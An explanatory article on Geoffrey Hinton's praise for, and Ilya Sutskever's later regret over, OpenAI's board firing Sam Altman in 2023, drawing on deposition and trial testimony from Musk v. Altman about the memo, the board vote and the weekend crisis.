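# Geoffrey Hinton's praise for the firing of Sam Altman, and Ilya Sutskever's regret over it

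## Hinton, Sutskever, Altman and OpenAI's board

On 17 November 2023 the board of the AI company OpenAI announced that it had dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, had voted for the dismissal. Three days later he wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his "participation in the board's actions". He then voted to bring Altman back, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who had supervised Sutskever's doctorate, won the Nobel Prize in Physics on 8 October 2024 and said that day that he was "particularly proud" that one of his students had fired Altman.

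Hinton was proud of something that Sutskever, less than a year earlier, had said he regretted. Whether the two men disagreed depends on what Sutskever meant by his post. He may have stopped believing in his reasons for removing Altman, or he may have still believed in them and regretted only that the company nearly collapsed and Altman was back in charge within days. Hinton's Nobel-day remark is also ambiguous. It could express a view about AI safety, a low opinion of Altman, or loyalty to a former student.

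### The three men

Hinton was born in Britain and joined the University of Toronto in 1987. He worked on artificial neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units, and continued through the 1990s, when most researchers had lost interest. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton wins Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024) traces the prize, which he shared with John Hopfield of Princeton, to the Boltzmann machine, a network that learns the patterns in a set of data and can produce new examples of them. In early 2023 Hinton left his job at Google and began warning about the technology. On the day of the prize he told reporters that AI would be wonderful in many respects, but he worried about "the threat of these things getting out of control".

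Sutskever was born in the Soviet Union in 1986, grew up in Jerusalem and moved to Canada at 16. He earned three degrees at the University of Toronto, the last a PhD under Hinton in 2013. His thesis was on training recurrent neural networks, which process sequences such as sentences. In 2012 he, Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky, another of Hinton's students, built AlexNet, a network that sorted photographs into a thousand categories. It won that year's ImageNet contest by a wide margin, and much of the field took up neural networks afterwards. The three formed DNNresearch, which Google bought in 2013, and Sutskever joined Google's AI research group.

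Sutskever had therefore been Hinton's co-author, business partner and colleague as well as his student. When Hinton speaks of "my students", he has plenty of reasons to think well of Sutskever.

At the end of 2015 Sutskever left Google to co-found OpenAI. He testified that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to do so, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. In 2023 he became joint head of OpenAI's Superalignment project, which aimed to work out within four years how to ensure that AI systems act as intended when they are far more capable than people. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, the next month.

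Altman's background was in business. He ran a start-up called Loopt and then Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches start-ups, before leading OpenAI, which he had co-founded. He persuaded Microsoft to invest billions of dollars in OpenAI, and the company released ChatGPT under his leadership in November 2022.

OpenAI's stated mission was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely and for everyone's benefit. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses even the ablest people in nearly every field. The safety conviction relevant to Hinton and Sutskever is the belief that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm and that preventing this should come before speed and profit. Many people believe the first part but not the second. Altman himself warned the US Congress about AI in 2023. Warning of danger is therefore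 weak evidence of a safety conviction, and giving something up for safety is better evidence.

### How a nonprofit board came to control a commercial company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Research on large AI models soon needed more money than donors were likely to give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. When it announced the company, OpenAI promised to put its mission "ahead of generating returns for investors". The nonprofit's board would control the company, and investors and employees would sign agreements accepting that the mission came first. A later version of the company kept this rule in its operating agreement. Not For Private Gain, a campaign over OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the agreement as giving the duty to the mission "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

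Microsoft was the largest investor. It began with $1 billion, and by 2024 its total had passed $13 billion, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. In return, Microsoft got a share of future profits, up to 100 times its initial investment, but no seat on the nonprofit's board.

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. Investors who dislike a firing can, at least in principle, replace the directors. OpenAI's board governed a nonprofit, which has no shareholders. Investors in its commercial arm had a claim on profits but no vote over the board, so the directors needed nobody else's consent. The bylaws also made the procedure quick, because a majority of directors could remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

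Three departures in 2023 had left OpenAI's board with six members by November, so four votes made a majority. Altman had one seat, and his ally Greg Brockman, the company's president, chaired the board. TelecomTV's *OpenAI announces leadership transition* reprints the board's statement of 17 November, which lists the four directors who remained: Sutskever and three independent directors. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology.

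Investors could not block the removal, but they could put pressure on the board because OpenAI depended on their money and computing power. The company also depended on staff who could work elsewhere. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them, and most of the staff threatened in the employee letter to go. The board had the legal power to dismiss a chief executive, but under this pressure it gave way within five days.

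The arrangement has since changed. Investors put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that their money would become debt unless OpenAI turned into a more conventional for-profit business. OpenAI did so in October 2025, after reaching an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has a 26% stake in the new company, worth about $130 billion at the time of the conversion.

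### Timeline

- 17 November 2023: OpenAI's board announces the removal.
- 20 November 2023: Sutskever publishes the regret post and signs the employee letter.
- 22 November 2023: Altman returns as chief executive.
- 29 February 2024: Elon Musk sues OpenAI and Altman in a California state court.
- March 2024: OpenAI announces the result of a law firm's inquiry into the removal, and Altman rejoins the board.
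- May 2024: Sutskever leaves OpenAI.
- June 2024: Sutskever announces Safe Superintelligence.
- 5 August 2024: Musk sues again, in federal court.
- 8 October 2024: Hinton wins the Nobel Prize in Physics and makes the Nobel-day remark.
- 1 October 2025: Lawyers question Sutskever under oath in the deposition.
- October 2025: OpenAI completes its restructuring.
- January 2026: The court unseals thousands of pages of evidence.
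- 27 April 2026: Jury selection begins in *Musk v. Altman*.
- 11 May 2026: Sutskever gives his trial testimony.
- 18 May 2026: The jury finds that Musk sued too late.

### *Musk v. Altman*

Most of the reliable information about the removal now comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk brought over a different matter. Musk, another OpenAI co-founder, put in $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and left the board in 2018. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a shared plan to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and of enriching themselves. He sought damages, which Reuters put at $150 billion, to be paid to the nonprofit, and wanted both men removed from their jobs. OpenAI replied that Musk was trying to hurt a competitor of his own AI company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI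 Chat With Musk*.

None of this required anyone to establish why the board had fired Altman, but a magistrate judge held that the firing was relevant to the case, which let the lawyers question the people involved. They questioned Sutskever on video in San Francisco for most of the day on 1 October 2025. Parts of his transcript were public before the end of the year, and a much larger release followed in January 2026. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, by the journalist Heath (2026), lists its contents: partial depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Brockman, Toner, McCauley, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, and Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer when Altman was removed.

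The trial lasted three weeks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict the same day. She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

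Musk called the result a "calendar technicality." The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he promised to appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle, because the date his time ran out is a question of fact, and appeal courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact. No appeal ruling is publicly known as of early December 2026.

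Musk was right that the jury decided the case on timing. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reproduces the verdict form, which shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) opens with Gonzalez Rogers's remark during the trial that the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", but the jurors did not have to say whom they believed. OpenAI's victory therefore does not show whether Altman misled his board, or whether Sutskever is a reliable witness on the subject.

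### What the sworn evidence is worth

Sutskever's deposition is still a much better source than what the public had in 2023. Reporters that November relied heavily on unnamed insiders, and within weeks they had variously attributed Altman's removal to a dispute over safety, his search for Middle Eastern money to make AI chips, and a research advance known as Q*. Readers could not tell who the insiders were or what they wanted. In the deposition, Sutskever answers under his own name and at the risk of a perjury charge, with hostile lawyers present and documents at hand, including the memo, his own 52-page account of Altman's conduct.

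In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, also asked Sutskever about a March 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article by Keach Hagey. She read him a sentence saying he had expected OpenAI's employees to cheer when Altman was fired, and asked if it was true. He said he had not expected cheering, only that people would not "feel strongly either way", a difference that matters for understanding his later regret. He confirmed another sentence from the article, which said he had been waiting for a board that might agree to replace Altman.

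The obvious weakness in Sutskever's account is his memory. He was describing events from two years earlier, and he often said that he did not remember. He thought it was "most likely" D'Angelo who had asked him for the memo, but he could not say when, and he could not confirm the month he had left OpenAI. His account of what he felt over one frantic weekend therefore deserves some caution too.

Sutskever also had money at stake. Heath reports that Sutskever held $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when Altman was removed, and in court Sutskever put his current stake at about $7 billion. At the deposition, his lawyer told him not to give a figure, and he said that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Refusals like this are common in litigation, but his financial ties give him a reason to go easy on OpenAI. If anything, that makes his criticism of Altman more believable and his kinder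 statements about the company a little less so. His new company complicates this because it competes with OpenAI. He also has a reputation to protect when he explains why he changed sides, and few documents could contradict him.

For anyone interested in safety convictions, the deposition's most serious limit is that lawyers chose the questions. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, wanted to show that Altman was dishonest, and Eddy wanted to show that the board had been hasty and inexperienced. Neither had much need to find out what Sutskever believed about dangerous AI, and at the trial Gonzalez Rogers ruled that existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, was outside the scope of the case. Eddy came near the subject once in the deposition, when she asked Sutskever whether he had viewed Toner and McCauley as experts in AI safety. His lawyer objected, the two lawyers argued about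 relevance, and Eddy moved on without getting an answer.

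## Why Sutskever voted to remove Altman

Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year before he voted. When Eddy asked in the deposition how long he had been planning the removal, Sutskever said that "planning" was the wrong word, because it "didn't seem feasible" while Altman had enough friends on the board. He was waiting for a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which emerged after three directors left in 2023.

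Sutskever already wanted to replace Altman a year before the removal, when ChatGPT had not yet been released. That was before the chip venture and the Q* research advance, which reporters offered as causes in the first weeks after the removal. Neither can have first turned him against Altman, though either might have affected the timing.

### From private doubts to the board

Sutskever talked to Murati first. He testified at the trial that they had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters. Murati had her own complaints and had put some in writing. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document of 30 September 2022, which she apparently shared with Altman. In it she wrote that "constant panic" over projects and people was causing "chaos and churn", and she asked Altman to bring his concerns directly to her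 so that she would not hear them from others. She also complained that the company's most-cited goal was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman did not mind how the company reached it.

Sutskever then took his concerns to Toner, though he said he had not dealt with her often that year. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Toner, in her video testimony, called his outreach a starting point for the decision to remove Altman.

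Toner was an unlikely ally for Sutskever. In October 2023 she had co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with its rival Anthropic's. Sutskever testified that he found the paper strange and thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish it. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and supported the idea "at least at one point".

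Toner said that Altman lied to other directors during the same weeks to push her out. By then, she said, the board was "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him", according to Fortune (2024). In one alleged lie, Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

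Sutskever's reaction to the paper fits poorly with the theory, popular in 2023, that a faction worried about AI safety had staged a coup. Toner had publicly criticised OpenAI on safety, and Sutskever responded by backing her departure. He may have objected only to a director criticising her own company in print, which would be a reasonable objection. Still, the two do not seem to have been working together on a shared safety agenda.

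### The memo

Sutskever had already told the independent directors what he thought of Altman when D'Angelo, or perhaps all three of them, asked if he had screenshots to support it. The deposition suggests a less organised effort than the year of gathering proof described in Reuters' headline. Sutskever had spent a year wanting Altman gone, talked to the directors once the board had changed, and compiled the memo because they asked for it.

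On the first page of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. When Molo asked him in the deposition what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered "Termination."

Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors. He kept it from Altman because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent it as a self-deleting email because he was worried about leaks. When Molo asked what harm a leak would do, he could offer only "a generalized concern". He also wrote a second memo, which criticized Brockman, and sent it to the board.

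If Altman was as manipulative as Sutskever believed, secrecy was sensible. But it also meant that nobody who might have corrected the memo read it before the directors acted.

### How much of the evidence came from Murati

Sutskever testified that "most or all" of the screenshots in the memo came from her. The table lists allegations that Eddy asked him about, the source Sutskever gave for each, and another person who could have confirmed or denied it.

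| Allegation in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | Who else could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misreported a company lawyer's opinion about a safety review | Murati, with screenshots | Jason Kwon, the lawyer |
| Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, relaying a conversation with the executive Brad Lightcap | Lightcap |
| The payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman | Murati | Brockman |
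| Altman set Daniela Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, against Murati | Murati | Amodei |
| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati gave him critical feedback | Murati, with screenshots | Diane Yoon, who sat in on meetings between the two |
| Altman told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | Sutskever's own experience | Pachocki |

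Sutskever did not speak to Kwon, Lightcap or Yoon about these matters, and he did not check the Stripe story with Brockman. Asked why, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had "fully believed" what Murati told him. In the memo he suggested that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but he does not know whether they did, and he never raised it with the directors again.

He openly acknowledged the weakness of this method. Eddy asked whether he knew if Altman had supported or opposed a safety review of the model GPT-4 Turbo. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said, although at the time he had thought he did. She then asked if he had since learned facts that changed his view. He said no, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He added that secondhand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation".

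That is a criticism of how he built the case. He did not withdraw the case itself.

Murati's own testimony has since supported some of Sutskever's claims. When lawyers asked her, under oath, whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she answered "Not always", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. She agreed that he had undermined her and had pitted executives against one another. These claims were hearsay when Sutskever made them, but Murati was describing her own experience. Her testimony does not corroborate the Y Combinator story, which she had also heard from someone else.

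Murati now runs an AI company that competes with OpenAI, so she has some reason to think badly of Altman. But her list of complaints from September 2022 predates that company and supports the charge of chaotic management. In the reported parts, she does not accuse Altman of lying.

### Four votes out of six

The board's bylaws let directors add or remove a member "if a majority of directors concur", according to *Non-profit motives*, an article from November 2023. A simple majority could also dismiss the chief executive, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026).

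Removing Altman required a majority of the six directors, or four votes. Altman would not vote for his own removal, and the other directors expected so little support from Brockman that they did not tell him they were meeting. The plan therefore needed the votes of Sutskever and all three independent directors.

The removal could not have passed if Sutskever had voted against it or abstained, because the independent directors had only three of the board's six votes, one short of a majority. They could not have got round this by first removing Brockman or appointing a sympathetic seventh director, because either step also needed four votes.

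The vote to remove Altman could have passed if Sutskever had resigned. Assuming that the rule ignores empty seats, a board of five needs only three votes, and there were three independent directors. Toner's departure alone would not have saved Altman either, since Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would also have had three of the five votes.

D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner each had a vote as decisive as Sutskever's, but only Sutskever had also brought the complaint and written up the evidence. He was also the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI. Under the bylaws that OpenAI adopted in October 2025, he would have had no vote. According to Shopifreaks, dismissing the chief executive now requires the votes of two thirds of the directors who are not employees.

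Field reports that on 16 November 2023 the four signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reports a 4-0 vote.

Sutskever himself told Altman that he had been fired, according to Fortune (2023). Brockman wrote that evening that this happened on a video call around noon on 17 November, with every director but Brockman present. Brockman chaired the board, and a Fortune (2023) article on the board's powers pointed out that a chair usually decides when the board meets. The other directors removed him from the board shortly after firing Altman, and he quit the company when he heard.

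### What the directors held against Altman

The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Testimony has since provided many, and most concern his honesty with the board or how he managed people.

Toner testified that the directors had talked of "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause". Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, which excerpts a Business Insider report, includes her fuller list: Altman's honesty and candour, his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of board processes, and the concerns raised by Sutskever and Murati, two of his senior managers. She testified that their concerns had materially advanced the board's own.

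The launch of ChatGPT is the best-known example of poor candour. Toner testified that the board learned of it from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, then a director, said the whole board had objected to the lack of communication. Zilis has children with Musk, so she is hardly a neutral witness, but she and Toner agree on this point. Another complaint was that Altman had not been open with the board about owning OpenAI's start-up investment fund.

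In her video testimony, McCauley described "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight, and worries from senior staff, according to Piedmont Exedra. She said Altman's behaviour had led to "repeated crisis events" and that others at the company were starting to copy his dishonesty. Atkins (2026) reports the phrase quoted in the title of *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*. McCauley's basic complaint was that a nonprofit board can supervise a company only if the chief executive tells the board the truth, and that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

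The management complaints came mainly from inside the company. Murati said Altman told different people different things, often whatever each wanted to hear, and had trouble making controversial decisions. Sutskever had a similar complaint about an older dispute. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought the demands were unfair, and in the memo he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them.

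A smaller set of allegations concerns safety procedures, and Murati's is the most detailed. OpenAI had a deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through it. When a lawyer asked if Altman had been telling the truth, she said "No", according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026). She had checked with Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". She then made sure the model went through review.

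The first row of the table refers to this episode, which involved GPT-4 Turbo. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Molo went further and contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review, which Murati's testimony contradicts. If she is right, Altman said something false that could have led OpenAI to skip a safety check, but OpenAI didn't skip it because she asked a second person.

*Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the board also saw the deployment of GPT-4 in India as a red flag. Microsoft had tried the model there in Bing before the deployment safety board approved it. Toner also said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had more than once given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked.

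Even these allegations are mostly about honesty, since the complaint is that Altman told people untrue things about the checks. Nobody has testified that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous, or that Altman argued openly for a risk the board refused to accept.

### Altman's and Nadella's accounts

Altman denies being dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he testified. Molo began his cross-examination by asking if he was completely trustworthy, and Altman answered "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government. When Molo told him that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that. Earlier, when The Verge asked him why the board had lost trust in him, he referred the question to the directors. These statements do not address the particular allegations.

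His stronger complaint is about procedure, and the evidence largely supports it. The directors did not put the allegations to him before firing him. Sutskever testified that the board had rushed, and blamed its inexperience "in board matters". At the trial he added that it had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

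Nadella was blunter, calling the firing "amateur city" and testifying that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour behind it. Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake and he wanted Altman back, so he had reason to be critical of the board. But he ran OpenAI's largest investor and could speak directly to the people involved. If he could not get an example from the directors, they were explaining themselves badly. His testimony has little bearing on whether Altman lied to Murati, which Nadella was in no position to know.

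Bret Taylor, who has chaired OpenAI's board since Altman's return, testified that Altman had been "forthright with me and the other board members". Taylor was describing the period after that return, when Altman already knew that a board that distrusted him could remove him.

Some people at Microsoft thought Sutskever was chiefly responsible for the removal. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, sent colleagues his "best understanding" of events in an email on 19 November 2023, published by Internal Tech Emails, and began with Sutskever. In the memo, Sutskever complained partly about his own treatment, accusing Altman of "undermining Ilya, and pitting Jakub against Ilya". This grievance probably made him more critical of Altman, but it cannot explain Murati's complaints, or those of three directors who had no research job at OpenAI to protect.

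### How far safety was the motive

Sutskever explained his vote on the witness stand by saying that a company whose executives are working from wrong information is in no position to reach "any grand goal", WIRED reports. According to Reuters, he included creating safe AGI among such goals.

Sutskever seems to have reasoned that executives base their decisions on what the chief executive tells them, so if what they hear is conflicting or false, they will make bad decisions without knowing it. He seems to have thought that an organisation in that state could not be relied on to do something as difficult as building AGI safely. The GPT-4 Turbo episode is a small example, since an executive who had believed Altman would have let a model skip its review.

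It is unclear whether Sutskever made this connection in 2023 or only later. Piedmont Exedra attributes the words about safe AGI to the memo, which would make safety one of the written grounds for the removal. Reuters and WIRED present the connection as something he said in court. Their version is more likely, because Ortutay and O'Brien, who also covered his testimony, describe the memo as saying that the company was losing trust and productivity because of Altman's behaviour, and they do not mention safety. If the words do come from the memo, the case for a safety motive is somewhat stronger than presented here.

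The phrase "any grand goal" is very general, so the same argument would justify firing a dishonest chief executive at a company trying to cure a disease or land people on Mars. The argument for honesty at OpenAI therefore doesn't depend on any particular belief about how dangerous AI is.

Three other pieces of evidence suggest that safety was not the direct cause. The earliest is from Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, whom the board appointed interim chief executive in place of Murati the weekend after the firing. Shear wrote publicly that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job, and that the directors had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". He had only the directors' word for this, and he had a reason to reassure employees. But he wrote within days of the firing, before a lawsuit could have influenced anyone's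 account.

Murati's testimony contains the most serious safety allegation, but she called her criticism of Altman "completely management related" and said her issue was "about Sam creating chaos".

A special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review the firing. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including Sutskever, and went through more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the decision resulted from a loss of trust between the board and Altman, and that it "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or from the pace of development.

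According to the same summary, WilmerHale concluded that the board's public statement had accurately given its reasons and that the directors had acted within their discretion. But it also found that they had moved on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". That phrase means the board was not obliged to dismiss him, though it may still have had good reason to.

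OpenAI never published the report itself, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes, so outsiders cannot see how the firm treated the GPT-4 Turbo episode. The findings went to a committee of a board that had come in with Altman's return and had good reason to want the matter closed. Sutskever said in the deposition that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Larry Summers, the two directors Eddy named, but that he had been too far removed from the review to judge it. The summary deserves some weight mainly because it agrees with what Toner and Murati later said under oath, and neither of them had any reason to help OpenAI's new board.

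"Product safety" is also narrower than the fear that AGI could do catastrophic harm. A director might have no complaint about any existing product and still think that Altman should not be in charge of what came later. Some evidence suggests the directors did think this. McCauley testified that she had doubted the nonprofit's control over the company at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". In the early hours of 20 November 2023, when Altman was trying to get his job back, Murati texted him that the board did not care if everyone quit. According to her, the directors cared about keeping Altman's "hand" off "agi".

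That text message is the best evidence for a safety motive, because Murati wrote it during the crisis, just after talking to the directors. It is limited as evidence about Sutskever, because Murati was describing the board as a group and Sutskever signed the employee letter that same morning.

For the board as a whole, safety concerns probably made the conflict with Altman more serious without starting it. The directors had stopped believing him. This mattered more to them than it would have to an ordinary board, because they were supposed to supervise the development of AGI and depended on him for information about it. There is no known testimony that a dangerous model or a dispute over the pace of development made them act.

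Concern about safety seems an even weaker explanation for Sutskever's own vote. His testimony barely mentions AI risk, but that does not prove much because the lawyers had little interest in his views on it. But he chose the contents of the memo himself, and he wrote it in 2023 to persuade three directors. Two of them had serious concerns about AI safety and would have been receptive to an argument that Altman was endangering the world. Instead, he used the first page to accuse Altman of lying. Little in the evidence suggests that he would have voted out an honest chief executive who moved just as fast, and by his own "any grand goal" reasoning he would have wanted a dishonest one removed from almost any ambitious company.

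## Why Sutskever said he regretted it

Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, quote in full Sutskever's three-sentence post of 20 November 2023. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote. He said that he had never intended to harm OpenAI, that he loved "everything we've built together", and that he would do all he could "to reunite the company".

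Sutskever regretted his own part in what the board did. He did not say that the board was wrong about Altman, let alone that Altman had been honest. He did not name Altman, apologise to him or take back anything in the memo. The only harm he wrote about was harm to OpenAI, and he did not mention AI safety, AGI or the company's mission.

"The board's actions" is vague. By that Monday the directors had dismissed Altman, removed Brockman as chair, talked to a competitor about a merger and replaced the interim chief executive they had appointed on Friday. Sutskever could have regretted all of this or only some of it. Journalists have sometimes made his statement more definite. A CNN story carried by ABC7 News reported that he regretted "the decision", which implies that he meant only the vote.

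Sutskever's silence about the charges is weak evidence that he still believed them. Even if he did, he would not have repeated in public that the company's most popular executive was a liar while trying to reunite it. But if he had stopped believing the charges, he had a good reason to say so, because a retraction from the man who wrote the memo would have calmed the staff faster than anything else he could offer. He might still have held back on legal advice, since a retraction would have exposed the whole board.

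### From Friday to Monday

Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, about to watch a Formula 1 race, when Sutskever fired him on a video call. Altman asked how he could help, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a retelling of Karen Hao's book about OpenAI in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志. He flew home to San Francisco the same day and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". The phrase comes from a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. Altman told the reporters that his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day.

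The staff's anger was probably real, but a well-connected man at the centre of it was also working on it full time. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly about the firing, and he had not prepared for their anger or for that man's efforts.

Sutskever also testified at the trial that he stayed off the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to hire Altman, Brockman and other staff, Reuters reports. Nadella testified that he had been asking the board for clarity while preparing to hire OpenAI's people if he had to.

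Sutskever saw the trouble inside the company. At one meeting, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit. The directors were reluctant to give their reasons, and Sutskever, who had written 52 pages of them, did not publish them either.

### "Consistent with the mission"

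In the deposition, Eddy asked Sutskever about a remark Toner had made to the executives that weekend, which he remembered. The executives had told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not come back, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever thought she had put it "even more directly than that".

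Toner told *The Wall Street Journal* in December 2023 that she had been answering a company lawyer, who said the directors had to resign at once because they would breach their legal duties if OpenAI fell apart. She meant that OpenAI was an unusual organisation, in which the nonprofit's mission came before the company. The two accounts differ over who provoked the remark, but a company lawyer could easily have been among the executives at the meeting.

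Toner's answer was a defensible reading of OpenAI's own documents. The directors owed their duty to a mission, and a company can in principle become an obstacle to the mission it was founded to serve. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI even promised to stop competing with another safety-minded project, and to start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. But the answer was a disastrous thing to say to frightened executives, who heard a director tell them that the loss of their life's work might be acceptable.

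Sutskever's response to Toner's remark is some of the best evidence in the deposition about his regret. He said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, "but at that point in time, the answer was definitely 'No' for me". So he accepted Toner's principle but disagreed with her about whether it applied in November 2023.

This testimony is open to slight doubt because Sutskever had said a moment earlier that he did not remember his reaction at the time. He may have meant that he had forgotten what he said or felt in the room but still knew what he had believed, or he may have worked out his "definitely" later. His actions on the Monday fit his answer, which is a reason to accept it.

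### The call with Anthropic

That same weekend, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, which would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever said he learned of the proposal from Toner on a call with the other directors, then joined a second call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's side was excited but listed practical obstacles. He thought the calls were on Saturday, or possibly Sunday, and was sure they were not on Monday. The obstacles ended the talks "extremely briefly" after they began.

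Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. When Eddy asked why, he said, "I just didn't want to." He recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and that Toner was the most supportive.

Toner disputes this. After the transcript came out, she wrote that she had not made the call with Anthropic happen and that she disagreed with Sutskever's recollection that the others supported a merger. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition* quotes her post but overstates his testimony, reporting that he had named her as the person who suggested the merger. He testified that he did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her.

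Toner is the better witness on whether she herself wanted a merger, although she was writing on social media and Sutskever was under oath. Their memories conflict on whether the other directors wanted one. Neither disagreement matters much for explaining Sutskever's regret, because if he believed on Saturday that his three allies were open to handing OpenAI to its competitor, that belief could have influenced him even if it was wrong.

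### The employee letter

By Sunday night Murati was trying to bring Altman back, and the board replaced her with Shear. The employee letter was public by Monday morning.

Its signatories told the directors that firing Altman and removing Brockman had "undermined our mission and our company" and that their conduct showed they were not competent to oversee OpenAI. They accused the directors of negotiating in bad faith, never producing evidence against Altman and being willing to destroy the company. The last accusation probably refers to Toner's remark. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone at a new subsidiary, and that they would go there "imminently" unless the whole board resigned.

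More than 500 of about 700 employees had signed when Hetzner and Ivanova published their article at 10.45 that morning, New York time. The total later passed 700 out of roughly 770, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. One late count was 738. Murati signed first, 中国企业家杂志 reports. Sutskever was already on the list when it had about 500 names, so he signed before many of his colleagues.

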